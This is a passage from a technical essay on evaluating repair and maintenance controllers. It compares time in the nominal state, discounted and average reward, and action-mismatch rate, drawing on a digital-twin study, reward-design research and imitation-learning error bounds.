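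Needless repairs that never disturb the system are the opposite case. In the two-state system, the ideal controller and the one that always repairs have identical transitions, so they differ only in the second part.

Disruptive repairs fall in between, and Bayes' rule shows roughly where. If a controller repairs on half of all nominal steps, and each repair raises the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.06, then the start of a fault raises the probability that the controller was repairing at that step from 50% to 86%. If no fault begins, the probability falls slightly, to 49%. Each fault is therefore fairly good evidence of a repair, but only 3.5% of nominal steps end in a fault.

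Maintenance can also increase time in the nominal state, but that measure leaves out what the maintenance costs. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) compares four policies for replacing LED lights. The policy with the least time in deficient lighting, an average of 0.0028%, relied almost entirely on scheduled group replacement and replaced the most lights. The study calculated each policy's cost for three cases, in which replacements and site visits cost the same, visits cost 100 times as much, or replacements cost 100 times as much. A different policy was cheapest in each case, and it was never the one with the least time in deficient lighting. The early replacements prevent failures, so they aren't needless in the sense of the two-state example. But a manager who considered only time in deficient lighting would choose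 the policy with the most replacements in all three cases.

### Adding "under repair" as a state

An engineer might object that the states are poorly chosen, because a machine being recalibrated is hardly in normal service and should not count as nominal. If "under repair" were a separate state, time spent on needless repairs would no longer count as time in the nominal state.

This works because we can define each new state as a pair (s, a) of the old state and the action the controller is applying. The probability of moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′) is then T(s, a, s′) π(a′|s′). In the long run, the system spends a fraction d(s) π(a|s) of its time in (s, a), which equals d(s, a), so the state occupancy of the new system is the state-action occupancy of the old one.

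| Controller | Nominal, left alone | Nominal, under repair | Faulty, under repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only faults | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Always repairs | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Once the action is part of the state, the two controllers that had equal occupancy differ as much as possible, and the reward depends only on the new state. This conversion is standard, and the US Naval Academy sets it as a course exercise. Najafi and Mirzaei also suggest adding an indicator of the action in progress to the state, but their purpose is to represent repairs that take time to finish.

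For a controller that acts on its memory of past labels, Li and Pozzi pair the true state with the state of that memory. The memory determines the action, so summing the time in true state s over all memory states that lead to action a gives d(s, a) again.

The objection is right that richer states fix the metric, but they do so by adding the missing data. The evaluator now needs a log of the controller's actions, matched to the true state at each moment. The resulting figure doesn't depend on a reward table, so "nominal and left alone 98% of the time" means the same thing to people who disagree about how much to penalize a repair.

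A single "under repair" state is simpler to record, but it mixes necessary and needless repairs. Suppose a controller in the two-state system repairs every fault and also 8.2% of nominal steps, and these repairs do no damage. The system is under repair 10% of the time, and four fifths of that time goes to needless repairs. A less reliable system, with a fault probability of 1/18 per step and an ideal controller, is also under repair exactly 10% of the time. In both cases the system is nominal and left alone for the other 90%.

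Reliability engineers already choose between narrower and broader definitions of downtime. Adams, in *Availability*, a NASA summary of the terms, distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only corrective or unscheduled maintenance as downtime, from achieved availability, which also counts preventive or scheduled maintenance. If the controller that always repairs logged its needless repairs as preventive work, its inherent availability would be 98% and its achieved availability zero. If it logged them as unscheduled work, both would be zero. Adams notes that achieved availability is harder to determine, particularly because the data are harder to collect.

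Even with a full set of richer states, time in each state shows only how long repairs last. *Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of bearing maintenance, treats a bearing as down during the step in which it is serviced and charges a separate 25 for the service. An active bearing costs 1 per step to operate. Time under repair would therefore count one step for a service that costs as much as 25 steps of operation. Weighting each state by its cost would correct this, but the result would be the average reward again.

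Another solution is to keep the definition of availability and report a cost alongside it. The US Department of Defense instruction *Sustainment Health Metrics in Support of Materiel Availability* (2024) does this for major weapon systems. It uses availability to measure how effective maintenance is, and maintenance cost per day of availability to measure how efficient it is. In the two-state system, a similar ratio clearly separates two controllers with the same occupancy. The ideal controller makes 0.02 repairs per nominal step, and the one that always repairs makes 1.02, or 51 times as many.

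The instruction's test for excessive cost is less suited to finding needless repairs. It applies to weapon systems whose cost per day of availability has risen by more than 10% in each of the previous three fiscal years. A controller that made needless repairs at a steady rate from its first day would pass, because its costs would be high but not rising.

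## What cumulative reward adds and what it depends on

Cumulative reward can reflect needless repairs because its reward table has an entry for every action in every state. In the digital twin, a needless repair earns 1.1 to 1.5 points less per step than leaving the healthy system alone, whether or not the repair disturbs anything.

If the reward is 1 for each step in the nominal state and 0 for every other step, cumulative reward loses this advantage, because the average reward then equals the fraction of time spent in that state.

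The total also doesn't show which kind of mistake lowered it. A needless repair loses 1.1 points, and ignoring a noisy sensor for one step loses 1.2 compared with making the best repair. If only these immediate losses are counted, a controller that falls 13.2 points short could have made needless repairs for twelve steps or ignored a noisy sensor for eleven.

The score depends on more than the reward table. Knox explains in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that how policies rank by return depends on the reward function, the discounting and the distribution of starting states. In the digital-twin study, the discounting and the distribution of starting states have a large effect.

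### A healthy start and a short horizon

Najafi and Mirzaei start their runs in the nominal state. Their discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.503 per second, and faults arrive at a rate of 0.15 per second. A healthy system that the controller leaves alone earns 50 points per second. Discounting and the arrival of a fault both cut off this income at a constant rate, so the two rates add up. The expected reward before the first fault is

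50 / (0.503 + 0.15) ≈ 76.6.

If discounting represents a chance that the run stops, as Kaelbling and colleagues interpret it, then 77% of runs (0.503/0.653) stop before anything has gone wrong. About three quarters of the score therefore comes from a period with nothing to repair.

Subtracting 76.6 from each controller's published return leaves the part it earned after the first fault. The last column divides this by the 22.9 points that a perfectly healthy system would have earned over the same period.

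| Controller | Return after the first fault | Average reward per step after the first fault, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | +22.8 | +1.00 |
| Belief-based planner | +17.3 | +0.76 |
| Waiting rule | +5.0 | +0.22 |
| Ranking heuristic | −3.7 | −0.16 |
| No intervention | −10.0 | −0.44 |

The gaps between controllers are the same as before, but the percentages differ. Najafi and Mirzaei write that the planner recovers about 95% of the optimal controller's performance, which is the ratio of the two full returns. Counting only the reward earned after the first fault, the ratio is 76%.

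This calculation uses the published parameters and assumes that no controller makes needless repairs before the first fault. The assumption holds by definition for the optimal controller and for no intervention, but the other controllers act on labels that are occasionally wrong. If the ranking heuristic spends 11% of this early period on needless repairs, the rate that single false labels and its half-second hold would produce, it loses at least 9 points before the first fault. Its calculated return after the fault then becomes positive, at about +5.6 or more.

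However, the assumption can't be very far off. Since no controller can earn more than 22.9 points after the first fault, the heuristic must have earned at least 50 of its 72.9 points before the fault. Even if it performed perfectly afterwards, it must have spent less than a third of the time before the fault on needless repairs, with earlier moments weighted more heavily.

A different starting state would change the scores much more. The published transition probabilities and rewards imply the following returns for a controller that never intervenes.

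| Starting state | Return with no intervention |
|---|---|
| Nominal | +68 |
| Noisy sensor | −32 |
| Drift | −42 |
| Changed dynamics | −46 |

The optimal controller earns about 99.5 from any of these states because it repairs faults within a few steps. It therefore beats doing nothing by about 32 points from a healthy start and by more than 130 from a faulty one. An evaluator would learn more about how well a controller handles faults from runs that start in a faulty state.

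### Average reward and its limits

Average reward doesn't depend on the starting state here. In the long run, doing nothing earns about 0.17 per step, or 17% of the optimal controller's average reward of nearly 1. When measured by discounted return from a healthy start, doing nothing earns 67% as much as the optimal controller.

Naik and colleagues show that average reward equals 1 − γ times the average discounted return across all states, with each state weighted by the share of time the system spends in it. An unattended digital twin spends about 53% of its time in the nominal state, 18% with a noisy sensor, 12% in drift and 17% with changed dynamics. Weighting the four returns above by these shares gives about 17, and multiplying by 1 − γ, or 0.01, gives 0.17 again. The difference between 67% and 17% therefore comes entirely from starting every run in the best state.

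Najafi and Mirzaei varied the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.999 but reported only the time in the nominal state, not the returns. The published parameters are enough to calculate how the discount factor affects the score for doing nothing in an endless run that starts healthy.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Share of the total weight before the first fault | Score for doing nothing, relative to a run with no faults |
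|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 s | 97% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 s | 94% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 77% | 68% |
| 0.999 | 20 s | 25% | 28% |
| Average reward | unlimited | 0% | 17% |

At a discount factor of 0.90, a controller that ignores every fault earns 95% of a perfect score, but one that makes needless repairs from the first step would score very badly, even if it repaired every fault immediately. With a short horizon, the return therefore mainly measures whether the controller avoids needless repairs early in the run, and hardly measures whether it repairs faults.

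The discount factor can also change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues give an example in which a controller chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. At a discount factor of 0.8, the later reward is worth less than 1, so the controller should take the immediate one. At 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.9, so the controller should wait. In the digital twin, Najafi and Mirzaei found the same optimal policy at all four discount factors, but the choice of discount factor still affects how far apart the controllers' scores are.

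Others share Naik and colleagues' objection to discounting in tasks with no natural end. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, consider discounting a problem wherever the environment has none of its own. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that setting the discount factor very close to 1, which reduces the influence of the starting state, makes learning slow and sometimes unstable. That drawback matters more for training a controller than for scoring a finished one, since the evaluator only has to add up rewards.

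Kazemi and colleagues explain that learning methods for average reward usually require that some policy can take the system from any state to any other. The digital twin meets this condition, but a machine that can be damaged beyond repair does not. If every available controller eventually destroys the machine, they all have the same long-run average, which is the reward for a broken machine. A controller that keeps the machine running for ten years scores no better than one that ruins it in a week. A discounted or fixed-length total is better for such a system, with a horizon that matches the machine's expected life.

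### Testing the reward table

The rewards are a matter of judgment. Najafi and Mirzaei built their reward table on three principles: in the nominal state, leaving the system alone should earn the most; for each fault, the repair that targets it should earn the most; and mismatched repairs should carry a small penalty. They then changed the table in three ways, recomputed the optimal policy and the planner's policy each time, and simulated 200 runs per controller.

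In one test, every reward was multiplied by 0.5 or 2. This can't by itself change the order of the controllers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that two reward functions rank all behaviour identically if the expected returns under one are a positive multiple of those under the other, plus a constant. Doubling or halving the rewards doubles or halves every return, so any change of order in this test would come from chance or from a planner that had found a different approximate solution.

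Another test multiplied only the negative rewards by 0.5 or 2. This has little effect on how heavily the table punishes needless repairs, because most of that punishment is the +1.0 reward that the controller gives up, which stayed fixed. Doubling the penalties raises the total loss from needlessly reducing a sensor's weight from 1.1 to 1.2, and halving them lowers it to 1.05. The penalties for ignoring faults do double or halve, so the long-run average reward for doing nothing falls from 0.17 to −0.19 when they double and rises to 0.35 when they halve.

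The last test added random noise to each entry, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. A needless sensor repair would carry no penalty only if the noise closed a gap of 1.1 between two entries, which is almost four standard deviations of their difference at the highest noise level.

Najafi and Mirzaei report that the order of the controllers was "mostly preserved" in all three tests. The tests show that moderate errors in the table are unlikely to reverse the ranking. But no version of the table gave needless repairs a small penalty, so the tests don't cover that case.

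Suppose instead that each state gives the reward the published table lists for taking no action there, and any repair subtracts 0.1. The deduction is the same in every state, as in Georgia Tech's machine. If the ranking heuristic keeps the system nominal 81% of the time, it would earn at least 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.19 × 1.1 ≈ 0.52 per step, even if it applied a repair at every step and every fault were of the kind with the lowest reward. Doing nothing would still earn 0.17 and the optimal controller about 0.99, so the heuristic would achieve at least 43% of the possible improvement. By the published discounted return, it achieves 19%. The comparison is rough because the two percentages weight time differently, but the "collapse" in reward is clearly due in large part to the penalty for needless repairs.

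Which table is better depends on what a repair does to a working system. The published table removes the entire value of healthy operation during a repair. This is reasonable if the twin's output is useless in the meantime, as it might be while an engineer replaces its model of the plant. It is harder to justify for a small change in how the twin averages two good sensors.

The tests also looked mainly at the order of the controllers, whereas the claim of a collapse is about distances.

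### Reward functions that score a crash above staying parked

A plausible reward function can go badly wrong, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs, examines ten of the reward functions in detail, and develops eight sanity checks. Four identify definite faults: rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes, disagreement with people's clear preferences, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a program can learn to exploit. The other four identify warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task.

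To check whether the reward functions matched people's preferences, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score. In a simple example of this from Knox's slides, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while the parked car earns 0.

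The risk check adds a successful trip and asks how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. The two options are equal when the probability of success p satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. This reward function would approve of a car that crashed on one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted the same threshold into kilometres per collision for the published reward functions. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that.

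In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function included some hint about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Such hints can speed up learning, but they can also penalise good driving, such as moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes and keep any hints in a separate function.

By this standard, the digital twin's reward table has a weakness, because every repair earns more in its target fault than in the nominal state. An engineer would presumably prefer an hour of healthy operation to an hour of faulty operation. The rewards mainly measure whether the decision suited the state, and only partly how well the machine ran.

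Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that experts often design rewards in this way. They asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners to write a reward function for a small grid world where a simulated creature must drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted. Many had treated the reward as a grade for each action in each state, but a learning algorithm adds rewards up, so a string of moderately good grades can total more than the reward for reaching the goal.

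Najafi and Mirzaei avoided this error. They calculated the optimal policy for their table, and it is the intended one. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to run the optimal controller, but it is not enough for comparing imperfect controllers. As Muslimani and colleagues point out, two reward functions can have the same optimal policy and still rank other behaviour differently. For example, the published table and the version with a flat repair cost of 0.1 have the same optimal policy, but the ranking heuristic looks very different under each.

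Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well with one discount factor may work badly with another. They trained learning programs on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid world and ranked the functions by how well the trained programs did at the actual task. The rankings for different settings, including discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, were largely uncorrelated.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no validation method other than the eight checks, but argues that some of them are impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic validation instead.

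Muslimani and colleagues measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person ranks several recorded runs, and the evaluator counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order, P, and in the opposite order, Q. Without ties, the measure is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

which ranges from −1 to 1. In the driving example, a person would probably prefer staying parked to a 10% chance of crashing, but the rewards of 10, 0 and −50 reverse these two. Ranking them along with a certain success and a certain crash gives six pairs, of which five agree, so the measure is 4/6, or about 0.67.

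In a test with 11 practitioners, people who saw this number chose the better of two reward functions 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who didn't. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked another 11 people to set the eight weights of a reward function for a simulated lunar lander. Programs trained with these reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the number and 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

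The measure has the same limitation as the digital-twin tests, since it reflects only order. Ranking the seven controllers by time in the nominal state gives the same order as ranking them by return, so the score is 1, even though time in the nominal state and return differ on how much the ranking heuristic is worth.

### Reward against time between failures

Engineers also judge systems by the mean time between failures, which can be as misleading about cost as time in the nominal state. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) shows this with a model of a computer system under attack. A journal rejected the paper in 2010 because its reviewers thought the model too simple for practical use, and Kreidl describes the version he posted in 2025 as essentially unreviewed. However, the model is small enough that a reader can check its formulas by hand.

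The system is either operating normally, under attack or in a state of security failure, and the controller always knows which. An attack begins on a normal system with probability p_A per stage. If the controller waits, an attack leads to a failure with probability p_F per stage. If it defends, for example by killing a suspicious process, it stops the attack with probability p_D per stage, and an attack that it doesn't stop can still succeed. It can also reset the system, which always ends an attack but repairs a failure only with probability p_R.

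Waiting carries no penalty except the damage done by any attack, c_A per stage. Defending adds a penalty of c_D per stage, and a reset carries a penalty of c_R. Kreidl shows that the best policy always waits when the system is normal and resets it after a failure, so the only decision left to determine is what to do during an attack.

Suppose p_A = 0.1, p_F = 0.2 and p_D = 0.5, and resets always work. An attack in progress does no damage in itself, defending costs 4 per stage, and a reset costs 5. A controller that waits out each attack then repeats a cycle that averages 10 normal stages, 5 stages under attack and 1 stage of failure. The system is normal 10/16 of the time, and the one reset per cycle costs an average of 5/16, or about 0.31, per stage.

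Defending shortens the average attack to 1.67 stages, and only one attack in six now leads to a failure. Kreidl's formulas give the following results for the three policies.

| Response to an attack | Time in normal operation | Mean time between failures | Average cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 62.5% | 16 stages | 0.31 |
| Defend | 84.5% | 71 stages | 0.63 |
| Reset at once | 90.9% | no failures | 0.45 |

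Defending looks far better than waiting on both time-based measures, but it costs twice as much. It reduces the cost of resets from 0.31 to 0.07 per stage but adds 0.56 for the defence itself. Unlike the needless repairs in the digital twin, this defence does what it is supposed to do, but it costs more than it saves. If defending cost less than about 1.72 per stage instead of 4, it would be cheaper than waiting, yet the time in normal operation and the time between failures would stay the same.

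The result is just as sensitive to the other costs. If an attack in progress does damage worth more than 0.45 per stage, resetting at once earns more cumulative reward than waiting. A designer who rounded this small amount of damage down to zero would therefore choose the wrong policy.

More seriously, Kreidl's model applies the cost of a failure, c_F, only for each stage in which the system stays failed after a reset attempt. When resets always work, c_F drops out of the formulas, and a failure costs no more than the reset that follows. This may be acceptable for a defaced web page, but it makes little sense for stolen data, which a reset can't bring back.

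Suppose each failure also causes a one-off loss L. The average cost becomes 0.31 + L/16 for waiting and 0.63 + L/71 for defending, and stays at 0.45 for resetting at once. Resetting at once then has the lowest average cost when L exceeds about 2.3, which is less than half the cost of a reset. Leaving L out of the reward is an example of the missing outcomes that Knox and colleagues warn about. The designer would have noticed the problem from the mean time between failures, because waiting, which has the lowest average cost without L, lets the system fail more than four times as often as defending does. A designer who can't put a number on L could limit how often failures occur instead of including them in the reward.

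Some conclusions hold for a wide range of costs. With the same attack and failure probabilities, waiting can be the best policy only if a reset repairs a failure more than about 81% of the time. Below that, resetting at once is better for any costs that Kreidl's model allows, as long as one stage of failure costs at least as much as a reset. People who disagree about the cost of a reset or a failure could still agree to rule out waiting.

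## Action-mismatch rate: how often the controller does the wrong thing

People who disagree about a reward table may still agree on the right action in each state, and the action-mismatch rate needs only that agreement. If π*(s) is the reference policy's action for the true state s, and d(s, a) is the state-action occupancy, then

mismatch rate = Σ d(s, a), where the sum runs over all pairs with a ≠ π*(s).

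In the nominal state the reference policy does nothing, so every mismatch there is a false intervention. In a fault state, a mismatch means the controller either did nothing or chose a different repair from the reference policy's.

Najafi and Mirzaei used the rate to find out whether the belief-based planner beats the ranking heuristic by intervening more often or by intervening more selectively, with fewer but better-aimed repairs. They simulated 500 runs of 20 seconds for each controller. The planner spent 8.7% of the time on the wrong action and the ranking heuristic spent 63.7%, so they concluded that the planner is more selective.

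The mismatch rate can't settle this without the occupancy figures, because a controller can also lower its rate by acting more. A controller that ignores every fault, for example, can lower its rate only that way.

### Separating needless repairs from missed ones

The ranking heuristic's system was nominal 81.2% of the time and faulty for the other 18.8%. Even if the heuristic was wrong throughout every fault, faults would account for only 18.8 of its 63.7 points of mismatch. At least 44.9 points must therefore be false interventions. The same subtraction gives a minimum for each controller's false interventions.

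| Controller | Mismatch rate | Time in a fault state | Minimum time on false interventions | As a share of healthy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based planner | 8.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Q-learning | 12.3% | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5% |
| REINFORCE | 13.1% | 8.4% | 4.7% | 5% |
| Waiting rule | 21.4% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Ranking heuristic | 63.7% | 18.8% | 44.9% | 55% |

The planner spent at most 14.7% of its time on repairs, because false interventions took up at most 8.7% and a fault was present 6.0% of the time. The heuristic spent at least 44.9% of its time on repairs. Together, the two measures support the conclusion that the planner intervenes less.

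Najafi and Mirzaei attribute the heuristic's high rate to missed noisy-sensor faults, false alarms in the nominal state, and the half-second hold, which prolongs wrong actions. The missed faults can account for at most 18.8 points of that rate, the portion that comes from fault states.

The hold also makes the controller continue correct repairs after they have worked. A correct repair usually works within two steps, but the hold lasts 25, so about 23 steps of needless repair follow each fault. With one fault per 333 healthy steps on average, that is about 7% of healthy time. This could account for most of the waiting rule's minimum of 10%, since that rule uses the same hold. For the ranking heuristic, false labels would add about 11%, but most of its 55% would still be unexplained.

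If the heuristic's true occupancy is the 93–94% from the discount-factor test, the minimum rises to about 57 points, or 61% of healthy time. The conclusion that most of the heuristic's errors are needless repairs therefore holds for either occupancy figure.

### The cost of each error

A mismatch rate counts every error equally. To get from errors to reward, an evaluator needs the cost of each one, which is the return that the controller would lose by taking the wrong action once and acting perfectly afterwards:

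g(s, a) = V*(s) − [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ],

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The best action costs nothing. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity, now known as the performance-difference lemma, that links these costs to the total. Applied to a controller and the best policy, it becomes

lost return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) g(s, a),

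where d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that this controller spends in state s taking action a. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short proof that works one step at a time. Suppose the controller runs for some number of steps and then hands over to the best policy. Letting it run for one step longer before the handover lowers the expected return by the cost of its action at that step, discounted to the start. Adding up these losses over all steps gives the full difference between the two policies.

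The sum holds for a controller that acts on labels or memory too, because it involves only the true states and the actions taken. For average reward, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. Since correct actions cost nothing, the identity then reduces to a product:

lost reward per step = mismatch rate × average cost of a mismatch.

Occupancy determines how much each state counts, and the mismatch rate within a state is how often the controller errs there. The reward table and transition probabilities determine how much reward those errors lose.

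Georgia Tech's machine is small enough to check this by hand. A needless repair costs 1. Continuing with a failed machine costs 1 more than repairing it in the current period and gives up a 2/3 chance of ending the period in the nominal state, which is worth 1, so a missed repair costs 5/3 in total. The controller that repairs after every BAD label makes needless repairs in 15% of periods and misses repairs in 10%, so it loses 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 5/3 ≈ 0.32 per period. This is the difference between its average cost of 0.65 and the best policy's 0.33. Missed repairs account for more of the loss than needless ones, although they are less frequent.

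The published rewards and transition probabilities give the following costs per step for the digital twin.

| True state | Wrong action | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Reduce a sensor's weight, or smooth the signals | 1.1 |
| Nominal | Subtract an offset | 1.2 |
| Nominal | Re-estimate the plant model | 1.5 |
| Noisy sensor | Reduce the weight of sensor B instead of A | 0.1 |
| Noisy sensor | Smooth the signals | 0.4 |
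| Noisy sensor | Do nothing | 1.5 |
| Drift | Do nothing | 1.8 |
| Changed dynamics | Do nothing | 2.0 |

In the nominal state, a wrong action loses only immediate reward. Ignoring a noisy sensor loses 1.2 immediately and another 0.3 later, because the fault is more likely to continue. Reducing the weight of sensor B works as often as reducing the weight of sensor A and earns only 0.1 less. It still adds as much to the mismatch rate as ignoring the fault, which loses fifteen times as much reward.

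In other fields, researchers who count errors often also report the loss from those errors, usually under the name "regret". *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) reports regret because its accuracy measure counts an action as wrong even when the action's return is nearly equal to the best. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for a choice between two actions, plain accuracy is the special case of regret in which every error has the same penalty. An intermediate option is to set one penalty for all false positives and another for all false negatives. For a repair controller, this would mean reporting false and missed interventions separately, each with its own penalty.

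*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tests how language models rely on imperfect partners, reports accuracy and a scaled regret. The scaled regret is the reward lost by each decision, divided by the difference in reward between the best and worst available actions. The second-best sensor repair scores 0.07, and ignoring the noisy sensor scores 1. Ignoring changed dynamics also scores 1, although it loses a third more reward, so the scaling hides differences in how much is at stake in each state.

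Errors that end a task make the problem worse. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a program that learns to drive near a cliff by copying an expert. If the program drives straight off the edge, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is easy to copy, so the program agrees with the expert almost all the time. Similarly, a repair controller that ruins a machine in its first minute could match the reference policy from then on by doing nothing, if that is the best action for a ruined machine.

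### Doing nothing has a lower mismatch rate than the ranking heuristic

Najafi and Mirzaei report a 100% mismatch rate for the controller that never intervenes. This can't be right by their own definition, because doing nothing is the correct action in the nominal state. If the system is nominal 52.5% of the time, the mismatch rate is 47.5%. The rate would be about 40% if the system were nominal 60% of the time, which is the average that the published transition probabilities imply for 20-second runs.

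The published rates rank all seven controllers in the same order as return and occupancy do. After the correction, doing nothing has a lower mismatch rate than the ranking heuristic (47.5% vs. 63.7%), but its discounted return (66.6 vs. 72.9) and occupancy (52.5% vs. 81.2%) are still worse. An operator who chose between the two by mismatch rate would switch the heuristic off and leave the system faulty for more than twice as long.

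Part of the reason is that different errors reduce the reward by different amounts. Every error of the inactive controller is an ignored fault, which reduces the reward by 1.5 to 2.0 per step. The average reduction per error, weighted by the long-run time in each fault, is about 1.75. The controller therefore loses about 0.83 per step over all steps, which matches its average reward of about 0.17.

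The ranking heuristic makes more errors, so it loses less than 0.83 per step only if each error reduces the reward by less than about 1.30 on average. Its needless repairs each reduce the reward by between 1.1 and 1.5, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which of the two has the higher average reward. That depends partly on which repair the heuristic tends to choose when nothing is wrong.

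Timing also matters, because discounted return gives earlier steps more weight, while the mismatch rate counts all steps equally. The heuristic's return is 26.5 points below the optimal controller's, or about 0.27 per step. Dividing by its mismatch rate gives a loss of 0.42 per error, less than half the smallest penalty for a needless repair. The return gap and the mismatch rate are compatible only if most of the heuristic's errors come late in the run, which fits the earlier inference that it goes wrong mainly after the first fault. Needless repairs take up at most 24% of its time when earlier steps count for more, but at least 45% when all steps count equally.

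### The true state and the reference policy

In the field, an evaluator may have only the controller's labels, and treating them as the true state can make the mismatch rate meaningless. If a controller always applies the reference repair for its latest label, its mismatch rate against those labels is 0%, however inaccurate they are. The label-following controller on Georgia Tech's machine would score 0% this way, although its true rate is 25%.

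A good decision can count as a mismatch even when the evaluator knows the true state. The reference policy acts on information that the controller doesn't have, so some mismatches are unavoidable. The best decision can even be the one more likely to count as a mismatch. In Kreidl's example with a repair threshold of 0.1, a controller that assigns a 20% probability to a fault should repair, although four out of five such repairs will be false interventions. Tuning the controller to minimise mismatches would make it continue instead.

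One remedy is to compare controllers that have the same information. The planner receives the same labels as the ranking heuristic and has a mismatch rate of 8.7%, so at least 55 of the heuristic's 63.7 points are avoidable without better labels. Najafi and Mirzaei similarly divide the 26.5 points of return that the heuristic loses relative to the optimal controller. They attribute 21.0 points, which the planner recovers, to poor use of the labels, and the other 5.5 to not knowing the true state. The planner is approximate, so better use of the labels might recover some of those 5.5 points too.

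The reference policy also depends on the reward table, and small changes to the table can reverse close decisions. At the highest noise level in the reward tests by Najafi and Mirzaei, the optimal action sometimes changed in states where two actions had nearly equal rewards. Noise of that size would give sensor B's repair a higher reward than sensor A's in about 36% of tables. In those tables, a controller that always reduced the weight of sensor A would be wrong whenever a sensor was noisy, although its return might hardly change.

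*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses test problems with a known optimal policy, which avoids doubts about the reference. It runs every controller from the same starting states with the same random disturbances, and reports lost return as well as errors. For numerical actions, such as motor settings, it measures the average squared distance from the optimal action, so small deviations add little to the total error.

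Few operators know the optimal policy for a real machine, but some have a second controller that can serve as a partial reference. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, pair a learned controller with a safety controller, which overrides an action if it predicts that no safe sequence of actions could follow. They then retrain the learned controller to need fewer overrides. An operator can log the override rate without knowing the optimal policy, but the rate reflects only errors that threaten safety, so it would miss needless repairs that are safe.

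### How small error rates can grow

An evaluator can get a very misleading result by counting how often a new controller would have departed from a good operator's recorded actions, instead of letting the controller run the machine. The optimal controller keeps the digital twin nominal 99.5% of the time, so a controller that never intervenes would disagree with the optimal controller's records only 0.5% of the time. If that passive controller ran the system itself, nobody would repair the faults, and its mismatch rate would rise to 47.5%.

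In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert. If a program makes errors at a rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The chance of an error during the run is roughly Tε, and one error can put the program in unfamiliar situations where it keeps making errors for up to T steps.

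*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if the evaluator instead measures the error rate in situations that the program itself encounters, the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that any single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the earlier limit is 10 and this one is 0.1 × u.

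Najafi and Mirzaei measured mismatch while each controller ran the system, so their rates already include any errors that followed from earlier ones. In the digital twin, u is only about 2.0 because the right repair usually ends a fault within two steps. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small whenever the expert can recover quickly from the program's mistakes. If one wrong action can destroy the machine, u can be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first. A low mismatch rate is therefore much less reassuring for equipment that can't recover.

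Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method for training better programs. The program performs the task, an expert gives the right action for each situation that came up, and the program retrains on all the examples collected so far. The same procedure would suit evaluation, since it checks a controller in the situations its own actions lead to.

Later research suggests the severity of the problem varies. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines programs that copy an expert but see less than the expert does, as a repair controller with only labels would. Programs that learned only from the expert's records got much worse as tasks grew longer, while those trained with DAgger were less affected. The study suggests this happens mainly because the program can't represent the expert's policy, more than because it has too few examples. If so, collecting more records wouldn't fix a controller that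 lacks the true state.

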